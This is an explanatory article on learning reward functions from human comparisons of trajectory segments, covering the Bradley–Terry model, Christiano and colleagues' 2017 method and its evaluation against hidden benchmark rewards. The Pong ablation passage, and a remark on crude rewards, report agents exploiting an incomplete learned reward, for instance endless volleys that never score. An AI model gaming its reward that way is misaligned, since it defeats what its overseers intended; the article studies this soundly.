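# Human preferences between trajectory segments as the product of a hidden reward function, and how learned rewards are tested against it

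## Background: rewards, trajectories and models of choice

Reward learning from human preferences trains an artificial agent when nobody can write down in numbers what the agent should do. A person watches many pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A program then searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent sees and does) that would explain those picks, and the agent learns to collect as much of that reward as it can.

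The method assumes that a hidden reward guides a person's judgement, and that the person tends to pick the clip with more of it. It therefore treats each pick as evidence of that reward. The hidden reward is called the *true reward*, and the program's estimate of it is the *learned reward*. Researchers can test whether people choose in this way. They can also test whether a learned reward comes close to the true one, but only where they know the true reward themselves.

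### Agents, rewards and returns

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor divided into four rows of four squares, with a charging point in the top-right corner. The robot is the *agent* and the floor is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an *observation* from the environment and sends back an *action*, here a move up, down, left or right. Each move brings a *reward* of −1. Once the robot reaches the charging point, it stays there and receives a reward of 0 at every later step.

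The *state* is the square the robot is on. An observation may contain less information than the state. For example, if the robot senses only the walls right next to it, it gets the same observation on all four inner squares.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either one fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions. A *trajectory segment* is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory, which a person sees as a clip. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its *return*, and the rewards within a segment add up to its *partial return*. The shortest route to the charger takes six moves, so its return is −6. A route with a two-move detour has a return of −8.

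Many formulations also use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, to make later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the two routes have returns of −4.69 and −5.70, so the short one is still better, but by a smaller margin. When chance affects the robot's movements or its policy, policies are compared by their expected return, and an *optimal policy* is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds.

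Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that this standard setup already ranks trajectories, since one counts as better than another if its discounted rewards have a larger sum. Any two trajectories are then comparable, but a person might not be able to rank them, for instance when one treatment shrinks a tumour further and another is less toxic. The paper's own framework requires only a partial order, in which some pairs can be left unranked.

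### Why people compare clips

The reward for the grid takes one line to write, but rewards for most tasks are harder to specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. For a robot, the reward would have to be a function of its sensors, and a rough version will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Even when experts supply the numbers, they can be arbitrary. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a medical study that assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. That value seems hard to defend over −50 or −200, yet the choice can change which treatment the agent learns to recommend.

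One way around the problem is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a person demonstrates the task and a program infers a reward from the demonstration. This requires a person who can do the task, which is hard when the body being controlled has many joints and no humanlike limbs.

Another option is for the person to score the agent's behaviour directly. Christiano and colleagues judged that using such scores as the reward itself would take far too much human time, because the agents they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. It is also unclear what a score means. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes some methods that treat a score as a reward for the action just taken and others that treat it as a forecast of how things will go from there. Some trainers mostly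 reward and others mostly punish, and a trainer may stop praising an action once the agent performs it reliably. A method that assumes one meaning for the scores can fail when a trainer uses them differently.

Comparisons avoid much of this, since the person only has to say which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. They also found that people took hardly longer to compare clips than single states, and that comparing clips helped the agent considerably more. But one answer carries at most one bit of information, and Zhang and colleagues note that watching two trajectories may demand more time or thought than giving a single score. Since the person never supplies a number, turning their choices into numerical rewards requires a *preference model*,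 a rule that gives the probability of a person preferring one segment to another, given a reward function.

### From Thurstone to the logistic rule

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had worked on the same problem ninety years earlier. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) started from the fact that one observer, judging the same pair of handwriting specimens on several occasions, does not always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, called Case V, the curves for all specimens have the same standard deviation and the impressions vary independently. The share of judgements that favour one specimen then determines the distance between the two typical values.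 If 84 per cent favour A, then A's typical value lies about 1.4 standard deviations above B's.

Two of Thurstone's remarks bear on reward learning. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to pick one specimen as the origin and its standard deviation as the unit. The normal curve is a matter of definition for a single observer but an assumption for a group, and Thurstone thought the assumption safe unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

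The model now in general use uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Each item i has a positive strength π(i), and the probability that i beats j is π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). In a later review, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley highlighted applications in food technology, marketing research and sport.

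Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty arguments for the Bradley–Terry model. Perhaps the most direct, which I. J. Good gave in 1955, requires that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the log-odds of any contest must equal the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same model from the condition that the relative chance of picking A over B should not depend on what other options are available. The resulting rule covers any number of options, and the chance of picking one is its strength divided by the total strength of all those available. Christiano and colleagues call this the Luce–Shepard choice rule, after Luce and Roger Shepard, whose work on it dates from 1957.

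Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions also leads to the Bradley–Terry model if the impressions follow an extreme value distribution instead of a normal one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly. The choice between them therefore matters less than their shared assumptions that each item has a single score and that inconsistent answers are random error around it.

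With scores in place of strengths, where the score s is the logarithm of π, the rule becomes:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The sign ≻ stands for preference. Scores of 3 and 2 give e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the probability of choosing the first option is 20.1 / 27.5 ≈ 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 103 and 102 also give 0.73, as do −2 and −3. In one three-step clip from the grid, the robot reaches the charger in two moves and rests there, for a partial return of −2. In another, it wanders for three moves, for a partial return of −3. If people choose by partial return, with this amount of error, they will pick the first clip about 73 times in 100. Elo ratings in chess use the same rule on a different scale, where a gap of about 174 points corresponds to 0.73.

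A further quantity, the *temperature* τ, sets how closely choices follow scores. It divides the difference:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)) / τ))

For a score difference of 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.62. At temperatures close to zero, the better item is nearly always chosen, and at very high temperatures, both items are chosen about equally often. In reinforcement learning, the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution, and an agent can use it to pick its own actions with a controlled amount of randomness. When the formula describes a person's choices, the temperature and the scale of the scores cannot be inferred separately from the choices alone, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Christiano and colleagues write the rule without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting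 τ = 1.

### Fitting scores to choices

So far the scores were known, but reward learning has to estimate them from people's choices, usually by minimizing the *cross-entropy loss*. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the choice the person made. A choice with probability 0.73 adds 0.31 to the total loss, while the opposite choice, with probability 0.27, would add 1.31. The program adjusts the scores to make the total over all comparisons as small as possible, which is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

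Suppose a person compares segments A and B 100 times and picks A 73 times. If A and B have equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. If A's score is higher by 1, the average loss falls to 0.58. If it is higher by 3, the average loss rises to 0.86, because the model gives a very low probability to the 27 picks of B. The loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1, where the model's probability of picking A matches the observed share.

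The frequency of the contrary answers determines how far apart the scores lie. If A had won all hundred comparisons, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, and no finite gap would minimize it. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which is that for every division of the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

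In reward learning, a clip's score comes from a reward function that the program applies to each step, so fitting the function to a comparison between two clips also shifts the scores of clips that nobody has compared. Christiano and colleagues use a deep neural network as the reward function and fit it with this same loss.

### Preference-based reinforcement learning before 2017

Several groups had already trained agents from comparisons, on a smaller scale. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a simulated robot demonstrated a policy, and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. A linear function fitted to the rankings then estimated how good new policies would be. In a maze, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag,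 2012) added a way to choose the demonstrations whose ranking would help most. On a hill-climbing car and a simulated cancer treatment, it needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert trajectory. Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked the individual actions available in a state by simulating what followed from each. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) came closest to the later method. It used pairs of short clips that began in the same state, only ten steps long in most tasks, and modelled the answers with the normal curve. However, it assumed that the answers depend on a target policy rather than a reward, and that the clip closer to what that policy would have done tends to be preferred.

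Christiano and colleagues describe the earlier work as dependent on hand-coded features. That description fits the work of Wilson and colleagues, who chose inputs such as the angle of a pole or the speed of a car, but not *APRIL*, in which the program itself grouped the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of time spent in each cluster. Both papers by Akrour and colleagues used rankings of whole trajectories rather than clips.

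More seriously, the "expert" in these experiments was almost always a program. In the cancer task, it chose whichever trajectory ended the twelve months with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. Wilson and colleagues wrote a program that used the target policy to answer, with some random error. (A program that answers from the true reward is called a *synthetic oracle*.) People had trained agents in other studies of the period, but by giving scores rather than comparing trajectories. Synthetic answers can show that an algorithm learns from a few dozen comparisons, but they give no evidence about how people compare trajectories.

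To interpret a result of this kind, readers need to know who supplied the preferences, what counted as the true reward, and what the researchers measured. They might have measured the behaviour of an agent trained on the learned reward, the distance between the learned and true rewards, or how the learned reward ranks trajectories. In the cancer task, a program supplied the preferences, the sum of tumour size and toxicity stood in for the true reward, and the researchers measured that same sum under the best policy found. Success there means that the algorithm found behaviour that scored well under a rule the experimenters had written.

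## The 2017 definition and its probability model

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on the answers of real people, and to judge the results they needed to define what it means for a reward function to lie behind someone's preferences. Take two trajectory segments of the same length, σ¹ and σ², each a sequence of k observation–action pairs. A reward function r *generates* a person's preferences if:

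σ¹ ≻ σ² whenever r(o¹₀, a¹₀) + … + r(o¹ₖ₋₁, a¹ₖ₋₁) > r(o²₀, a²₀) + … + r(o²ₖ₋₁, a²ₖ₋₁)

The two sums are partial returns, so the person prefers whichever segment has the higher partial return.

### What the definition rules out

As written, the definition rules out no preferences. It covers only pairs of segments with unequal reward sums. Suppose r gives every step the same reward, such as 0. Because the segments have equal lengths, their sums are all equal and the condition never applies. Such a reward therefore "generates" any preferences, even random ones.

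The definition has content only if equal sums also mean indifference, so that the person prefers σ¹ exactly when σ¹ has the larger sum. Christiano and colleagues very likely meant this. Their synthetic oracle picked the segment with more reward and reported a tie when the rewards were equal.

On this reading, the person's preferences can't depend on the order of steps in a segment. Suppose a robot picks up a key in step x and reaches a treasure chest in step y. No reward function r generates a preference for (x, y) over (y, x), because the rewards in both segments sum to r(x) + r(y).

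The reward for a step also can't depend on the steps around it. Suppose a person prefers (x, x) to (y, y) but (y, z) to (x, z). The first preference requires r(x) > r(y), and the second requires r(y) > r(x). For example, x and z could both be a hop on a robot's left leg, and y a hop on its right. A person might prefer two left hops to two right hops, but like a right hop followed by a left one better than either, because that looks like walking. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same pattern for whole policies, where no reward on single steps can rank the mixed policies AB and BA equal and above both AA and BB. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that no such reward can capture certain orderings of trajectories.

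All of these examples depend on what counts as the same step. If the observation includes whether the robot is carrying the key, reaching the chest with the key and reaching it without the key are different steps and can have different rewards. Adding information to the observation can therefore make the definition fit preferences that it otherwise couldn't.

### What it assumes about people

The definition makes four assumptions:

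- **Additivity.** A clip is worth the sum of its steps.
- **No memory.** The reward for a step depends only on the current observation and action.
- **No discounting.** A good moment counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end.
- **One fixed reward.** The same function lies behind every answer.

Adding up step rewards to score a segment is useful because a person judges whole segments, while the agent needs a reward at every step. But the learned step rewards can be wrong, because many ways of dividing a segment's total among its steps fit the same human judgments. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that fitting rewards to whole segments and then using them step by step makes it much harder for the agent to work out which actions deserve credit. Their method instead updates the policy from whole segments.

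Christiano and colleagues qualified two of the other assumptions. In the Atari games, their reward function took in the last four observations rather than one, and they suggested a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step, for tasks that need a longer memory. They also thought it reasonable to add a discount, or to infer one from the person's answers. A discount would allow for a preference about the order of steps, but only for having the better step earlier. The model also assumes one fixed reward, but different contractors sometimes labelled the same Atari run.

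The contractors' instructions encouraged the kind of judgment the definition requires. Contractors were to consider only events they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent got into its situation. For a robot arm reaching for a target, they were to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at an intermediate distance throughout to one in which it was near for a while and far for a while. A sum of rewards can express this preference. If the reward at each step is minus the squared distance, distances of 0 and 2 give a total of −4, while distances of 1 and 1 give −2.

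The rule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, fits the definition less well. Contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right and, if the two were "roughly tied", the one in which it was higher. Suppose a contractor treats distances within 15 centimetres as a rough tie. The robot moves 100 centimetres in clip A, 110 in B and 120 in C, and is highest in A and lowest in C. The contractor prefers A to B and B to C on height, but C to A on distance. The contractor has followed the instructions exactly, but no reward function generates this cycle, because the sum of rewards for A would have to be larger than itself.

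### From partial returns to probabilities

People also give inconsistent answers, which the strict rule can't accommodate. To fit a reward, Christiano and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, with each segment's partial return as its score. With r̂ for the learned reward, the probability that a person prefers σ¹ is:

P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

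Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial return model. It weakens the strict definition by making the segment with the larger sum of rewards the more probable choice rather than the certain one. Adding one unit of reward at any step of a segment multiplies the odds of choosing that segment by e, or about 2.7.

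For example, if the first clip has step rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and the second has 1, 1 and 0, their totals are 3 and 2. The probability that the first clip is preferred is then 0.731, as it is whenever its total is higher by 1.

The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over all the comparisons in the database:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) ln P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) ln P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

The label μ records the answer. If the person picks σ¹, then μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0. The model has no separate probability for a tie, so if the person calls the clips equally good, both values are ½, and the loss is smallest when the two sums are equal. If the person can't compare the clips, the program discards the pair.

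Later researchers have changed the labels but kept the formula. In *PrefO2O* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues give indifferent pairs no weight in the loss, which discards the information that the two sums are close. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cao, Wong and Lin objected that three fixed answers can't express how strongly someone prefers a clip, so they allowed any label between 0 and 1. Under the formula, a label of 0.87 in favour of one clip corresponds to that clip's sum being about 1.9 higher. However, their simulated annotator set the strength of preference from the winning clip's reward alone, so two excellent and nearly equal clips would produce a strong preference.

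### The correction for random answers

The logistic curve implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because raters sometimes slip however easy the question is. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which changes the probability to:

0.9 × P̂ + 0.1 × 0.5

For partial returns of 3 and 2, this lowers 0.731 to 0.708. The effect is larger when the clips are further apart:

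| Difference in partial return | Probability of picking the better clip | With the correction | Loss if the person picks the worse clip | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 10.00 | 2.99 |

The correction limits the amount any one answer can add to the loss to about 3.0. Without it, a single mistake on an easy pair can add as much as dozens of correct answers on ordinary pairs, and the program will distort the reward to reduce that loss. The correction also changes the reward difference calculated from people's answers. If people pick one clip 70.8 per cent of the time, the difference is 1 with the correction and 0.89 without it.

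### What the noise adds

Inconsistent answers show how far apart two segments' scores are, because the share of answers favouring the lower-scored segment depends on the gap. Noiseless answers show only which score is higher. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls these cardinal and ordinal information, respectively.

Knox and colleagues show why the size of rewards matters. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with an even chance of winning w or losing 10. Gambling is the better policy only if w is more than 10. A person who compares single outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from their answers whether the agent should gamble.

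If the person answers by the logistic rule with a temperature of 10, they choose playing safe over losing 73.1 per cent of the time. They choose winning over playing safe 75.0 per cent of the time if w is 11, and 71.1 per cent if w is 9. Gambling is worthwhile exactly when the person chooses winning over playing safe more often than they choose playing safe over losing.

In practice this information can be hard to extract. At a temperature of 1, the person would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if w is 9 and once in 60,000 if w is 11. Nobody collects enough answers to see that difference, and random mistakes would hide it. People also rarely judge the same pair twice, so the program has to infer the rates from similar pairs.

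Noiseless answers can also give some information about size. If a person prefers (x, z) to (y, y), additivity implies that x exceeds y by more than y exceeds z. But the gambling task offers no such combinations, because each attempt ends after one rewarded step.

The larger doubt is whether people's errors follow the logistic curve at all. Someone may be unsure because a clip is confusing, not because the two clips are close in value, but under the model this still implies a small difference in reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to simulate human answers but offers a noiseless rule as an alternative when a language model does the labelling. Under that rule, a program searches for any reward consistent with every answer.

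Even so, they describe the Bradley–Terry model as a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and other 2026 papers agree. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, trace the standard formulation to Christiano and colleagues. They find that most methods follow it closely, adding only ways to reduce the number of answers needed or to improve policy training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, use the same logistic rule and loss but with a discounted return. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most work still assumes an undiscounted partial return, although Knox and colleagues object that people may judge by segment regret instead.

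### Rewards with a memory

Researchers have made the most direct attempts to fix the no-memory assumption. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, and *non-Markovian* if it depends on earlier events.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) added a hidden state h to the reward in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. At each step, a function updates h from its previous value and the current state and action, and the reward becomes R(s, a, h). The hidden state might record a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has a key, or a fact about the viewer, such as a mood caused by earlier events.

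They tested this on five tasks. In one, an agent had to collect a key before a treasure zone gave any reward, but the state included only the agent's position. A program computed the labels from the true reward, as total returns rather than comparisons. On the key task, a Markovian model predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76, against 0.39 for the recurrent network that did best across the five tasks. Agents trained on this network's rewards and hidden state came closest overall to the performance of agents given the true rewards and hidden state, and did better than them on two tasks. However, they had designed the tasks so that a Markovian reward would fail. The results show that a model can recover a memory from a program's labels, but they don't show that human judgement involves such a memory.

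Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human answers. They doubted both that rewards are Markovian and that people give every step equal weight, since people are very sensitive to remarkable moments. In their model, the score of a segment is a weighted sum:

Σ wₜ · r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on its own step, the model reduces to the 2017 one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, computes both quantities.

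The researchers compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored the agents by each benchmark's own measure of success. The transformer's reward improved most on a Markovian reward in mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, where agents averaged 49.4 with the transformer's reward, 20.2 with the Markovian reward and 58.8 with the benchmark's own reward. The gap between the two learned rewards was smaller in walking and hopping tasks (83.7 to 62.4) and smallest in manipulation tasks (74.7 to 72.8).

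Memory alone doesn't explain these gains. A recurrent network with memory but equal weights averaged only 24.3 in the mazes. The transformer also did well when a program answered from a Markovian reward with equal weights, where there was no human memory to capture. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer's use of history produces a reward that is easier to learn from. Their best evidence for memory is a double backflip, because a function has to keep count of the first rotation to reward the second. Hopper learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons with the transformer's reward but failed to learn it with a Markovian one.

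Later comparisons were less favourable to the Preference Transformer. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, matched the performance of transformer-based rewards with a simpler method that learns no separate reward function. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), switching to the Preference Transformer did not fix poor results on robot-arm tasks. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the Preference Transformer's rewards produced worse agents than Markovian rewards did, and attributed this to the transformer's difficulty with episodes longer than the clips it had learned from. People's judgements may well depend on what came earlier in a clip, but modelling this hasn't reliably produced better agents.

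### When the reward is known and when it isn't

Christiano and colleagues evaluated their agents in two ways. In a *quantitative* evaluation, they know a reward r and measure how much of it the agent collects. If r generates the person's preferences, an agent that has learned those preferences should earn a high total under r, ideally almost as much as an agent trained on r directly. The score describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't directly measure how close the learned reward is to r.

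If nobody knows a suitable reward, the evaluation can only be qualitative. Christiano and colleagues start from a goal in ordinary language, such as making Hopper do backflips, ask a person how well the agent's behaviour fits it, and present videos. They acknowledge that this is the situation in which their method would be useful in practice. Their numerical scores therefore come from tasks that already have a suitable reward and don't need the method. Using those scores as evidence about other tasks requires a further argument.

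The quantitative evaluation also depends on the condition that a reward function generates the preferences. This holds by construction for a synthetic oracle, but it is an assumption for human raters, and a high score can't confirm it. Christiano and colleagues tried to make the assumption more plausible by removing the penalty for large torques from the standard robot benchmarks' reward, because a viewer can't see torques in a clip.

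Kim and colleagues checked the assumption more directly by comparing their own answers with those of a program that always picked the clip with more benchmark reward. The two sets of answers differed often on every task. In one maze example, the human judge took account of the direction the robot was heading, which the benchmark reward ignored. Human mistakes would cause some disagreement even if the benchmark reward did generate the preferences, but they don't explain the maze example, where Kim and colleagues considered the human answer correct and the program's wrong.

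## Atari games and simulated robots scored by a hidden reward

Christiano and colleagues quantitatively evaluated their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding each benchmark's reward from the agent. They scored the learned reward by the true return of a policy trained on it. This is called the *rollout method*, and it is still common.

### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

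1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the learned reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories, each clip one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The program refits the learned reward to the answers and passes it back to the first process.

The reward therefore changes while the agent is learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which had already worked with changing rewards. These algorithms directly raise the probability of actions that earned more reward.

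The learned reward is the average of three neural networks, called an *ensemble*. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, so the three can disagree about a new pair of clips. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and asks about those on which the networks' predictions vary most. The person will probably see a pair if the networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred, but probably not if all three give 0.9.

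On the robot tasks, the first quarter of the comparisons show segments from an untrained policy. Comparisons then become less frequent, at half the initial rate after two million time steps, but they continue throughout training. The later ones show behaviour that the agent couldn't produce at the start.

### People, a synthetic oracle and the true reward

The experiments compared three conditions. In the first, people answered the queries. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had a one- or two-sentence description of each task, but one of the researchers answered for two of the robot tasks. In the second, a synthetic oracle answered the queries. In the third, the agent trained on the true reward without comparisons.

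On each robot task, people answered 700 queries and the oracle answered 350, 700 or 1,400. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 oracle answers, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as an oracle answer and equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers produced a clearly better agent.

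The Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 queries for each. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic labels eventually got near that level but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it. Agents trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest the shortfall may come from labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, or uneven working hours, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.

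Training on human answers worked worst on Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game about passing other cars, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent exploring at random hardly ever passes a car, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing, so the agent trained on their answers could learn something before it first passed one.

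The robot curves average five runs and the Atari curves three, except those for human answers, which each come from a single run. The large effects on Ant and Enduro have plausible explanations, but a small gap between human and synthetic answers on one game could easily be due to chance.

### What counted as the true reward

Christiano and colleagues changed the benchmarks' rewards before hiding them. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe the standard walking robot's reward as a combination of survival, forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Christiano and colleagues removed this last term, the torque penalty.

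The experimenters also changed how episodes end. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the task that no person supplied. If the learned reward is positive on most steps, for example, the agent can collect more of it by staying on its feet. The experimenters replaced these endings with a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the answers. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent and blacked out the score. For every game except Pong, they also added a penalty for the end of a game to the oracle's reward.

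The contractors' instructions could differ from this reward. For Ant, they were told to judge first by whether the robot was standing upright or, failing that, by how high its centre was, and to use speed to the right only to break ties. The benchmark's reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but it adds the bonus to the other terms, so enough speed can make up for poor posture, which the instructions don't allow.

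The human preferences on Ant therefore came from a different rule than the one that scored the agent. The oracle's preferences came from the scoring rule itself, but the agent trained on them scored lower, so a high score on Ant didn't mean that the true reward had generated the preferences.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

If training always found an optimal policy, training on a learned reward could never beat training on the true one, because an optimal policy for the true reward already has the highest possible true return. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and how close it gets depends partly on how much guidance the reward gives along the way.

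Suppose the robot on the grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and 0 for everything else. It moves at random and learns nothing until it happens to reach the charger. Now suppose the reward also adds 0.1 for each move towards the charger and subtracts 0.1 for each move away. The robot learns something from its first move, and reaching the charger is still the best thing it can do. Changing a reward to make learning easier is called *reward shaping*. Christiano and colleagues think their learned rewards may have had a similar effect, because the fitting procedure gives positive rewards to behaviour that is usually followed by high reward.

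An agent's score under the hidden reward is a poor measure of the accuracy of the learned reward used to train it. If another reward reliably trains higher-scoring agents than the hidden reward does, ranking by score puts the less accurate reward first, because the hidden reward is the one being estimated. The score also depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training, which is one reason researchers later proposed measuring the distance between reward functions directly.

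### Taking the method apart

Christiano and colleagues also ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time. For these, they used 700 synthetic labels on each robot task and about 5,500 on each Atari game.

The most informative ablation collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. The early clips came from an untrained agent, which presumably lost many points and won very few, so the comparisons contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little that getting it past the opponent is good. The agent therefore maximized a learned reward that captured only part of the true one.

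This learned reward failed on behaviour that its comparisons didn't cover, though it may have fitted the comparisons themselves well. The agent reached that behaviour because training on the reward had changed how it played. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

In another ablation, the oracle reported the total true reward of each trajectory segment, and the program fitted the learned reward to those totals. A total gives far more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies widely, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

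Longer clips gave more help per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that their time grew roughly in line with clip length. The experimenters therefore chose the shortest clips for which time grew in this way. Their method for choosing questions, which picked the pairs with the most disagreement, did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

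### Plotting the learned reward against the true one

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues extended the method to nine games. In most of their experiments, the agent began by imitating an expert player. They also replaced the policy gradient algorithm with deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict how much future reward each action will bring. A synthetic oracle answered most of the queries, up to 6,800 per game, and contractors answered the rest.

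Some of their agents learned from synthetic labels without any demonstrations, as in 2017, which allows a comparison of game scores under the two algorithms:

| Game | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

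In both studies, the oracle based its answers on the game's reward, and the reward networks were nearly the same. The extra labels can't explain why results on BeamRider and Qbert got worse. The policy gradient algorithm also does poorly on Enduro when it trains on the true reward, so a score of 0 there is weak evidence about the learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues give four possible causes of a low score. The learned reward may fit the answers badly, or the agent may fail to maximize it. With human answers, the annotator may also make mistakes or want something other than a high score. To separate these causes, they plotted the learned reward against the true reward for trained agents, summing each over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and offset, the plot is a straight line.

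With synthetic labels, the points generally lay close to a line, especially over the longer stretches, so a bad fit was rarely the main problem. The size of rewards was harder to learn than their order. An oracle gives the same answer when it compares a reward of 10 with one of 11 as when it compares 10 with 100, and the program can learn the difference only if it is also given other pairs that link them.

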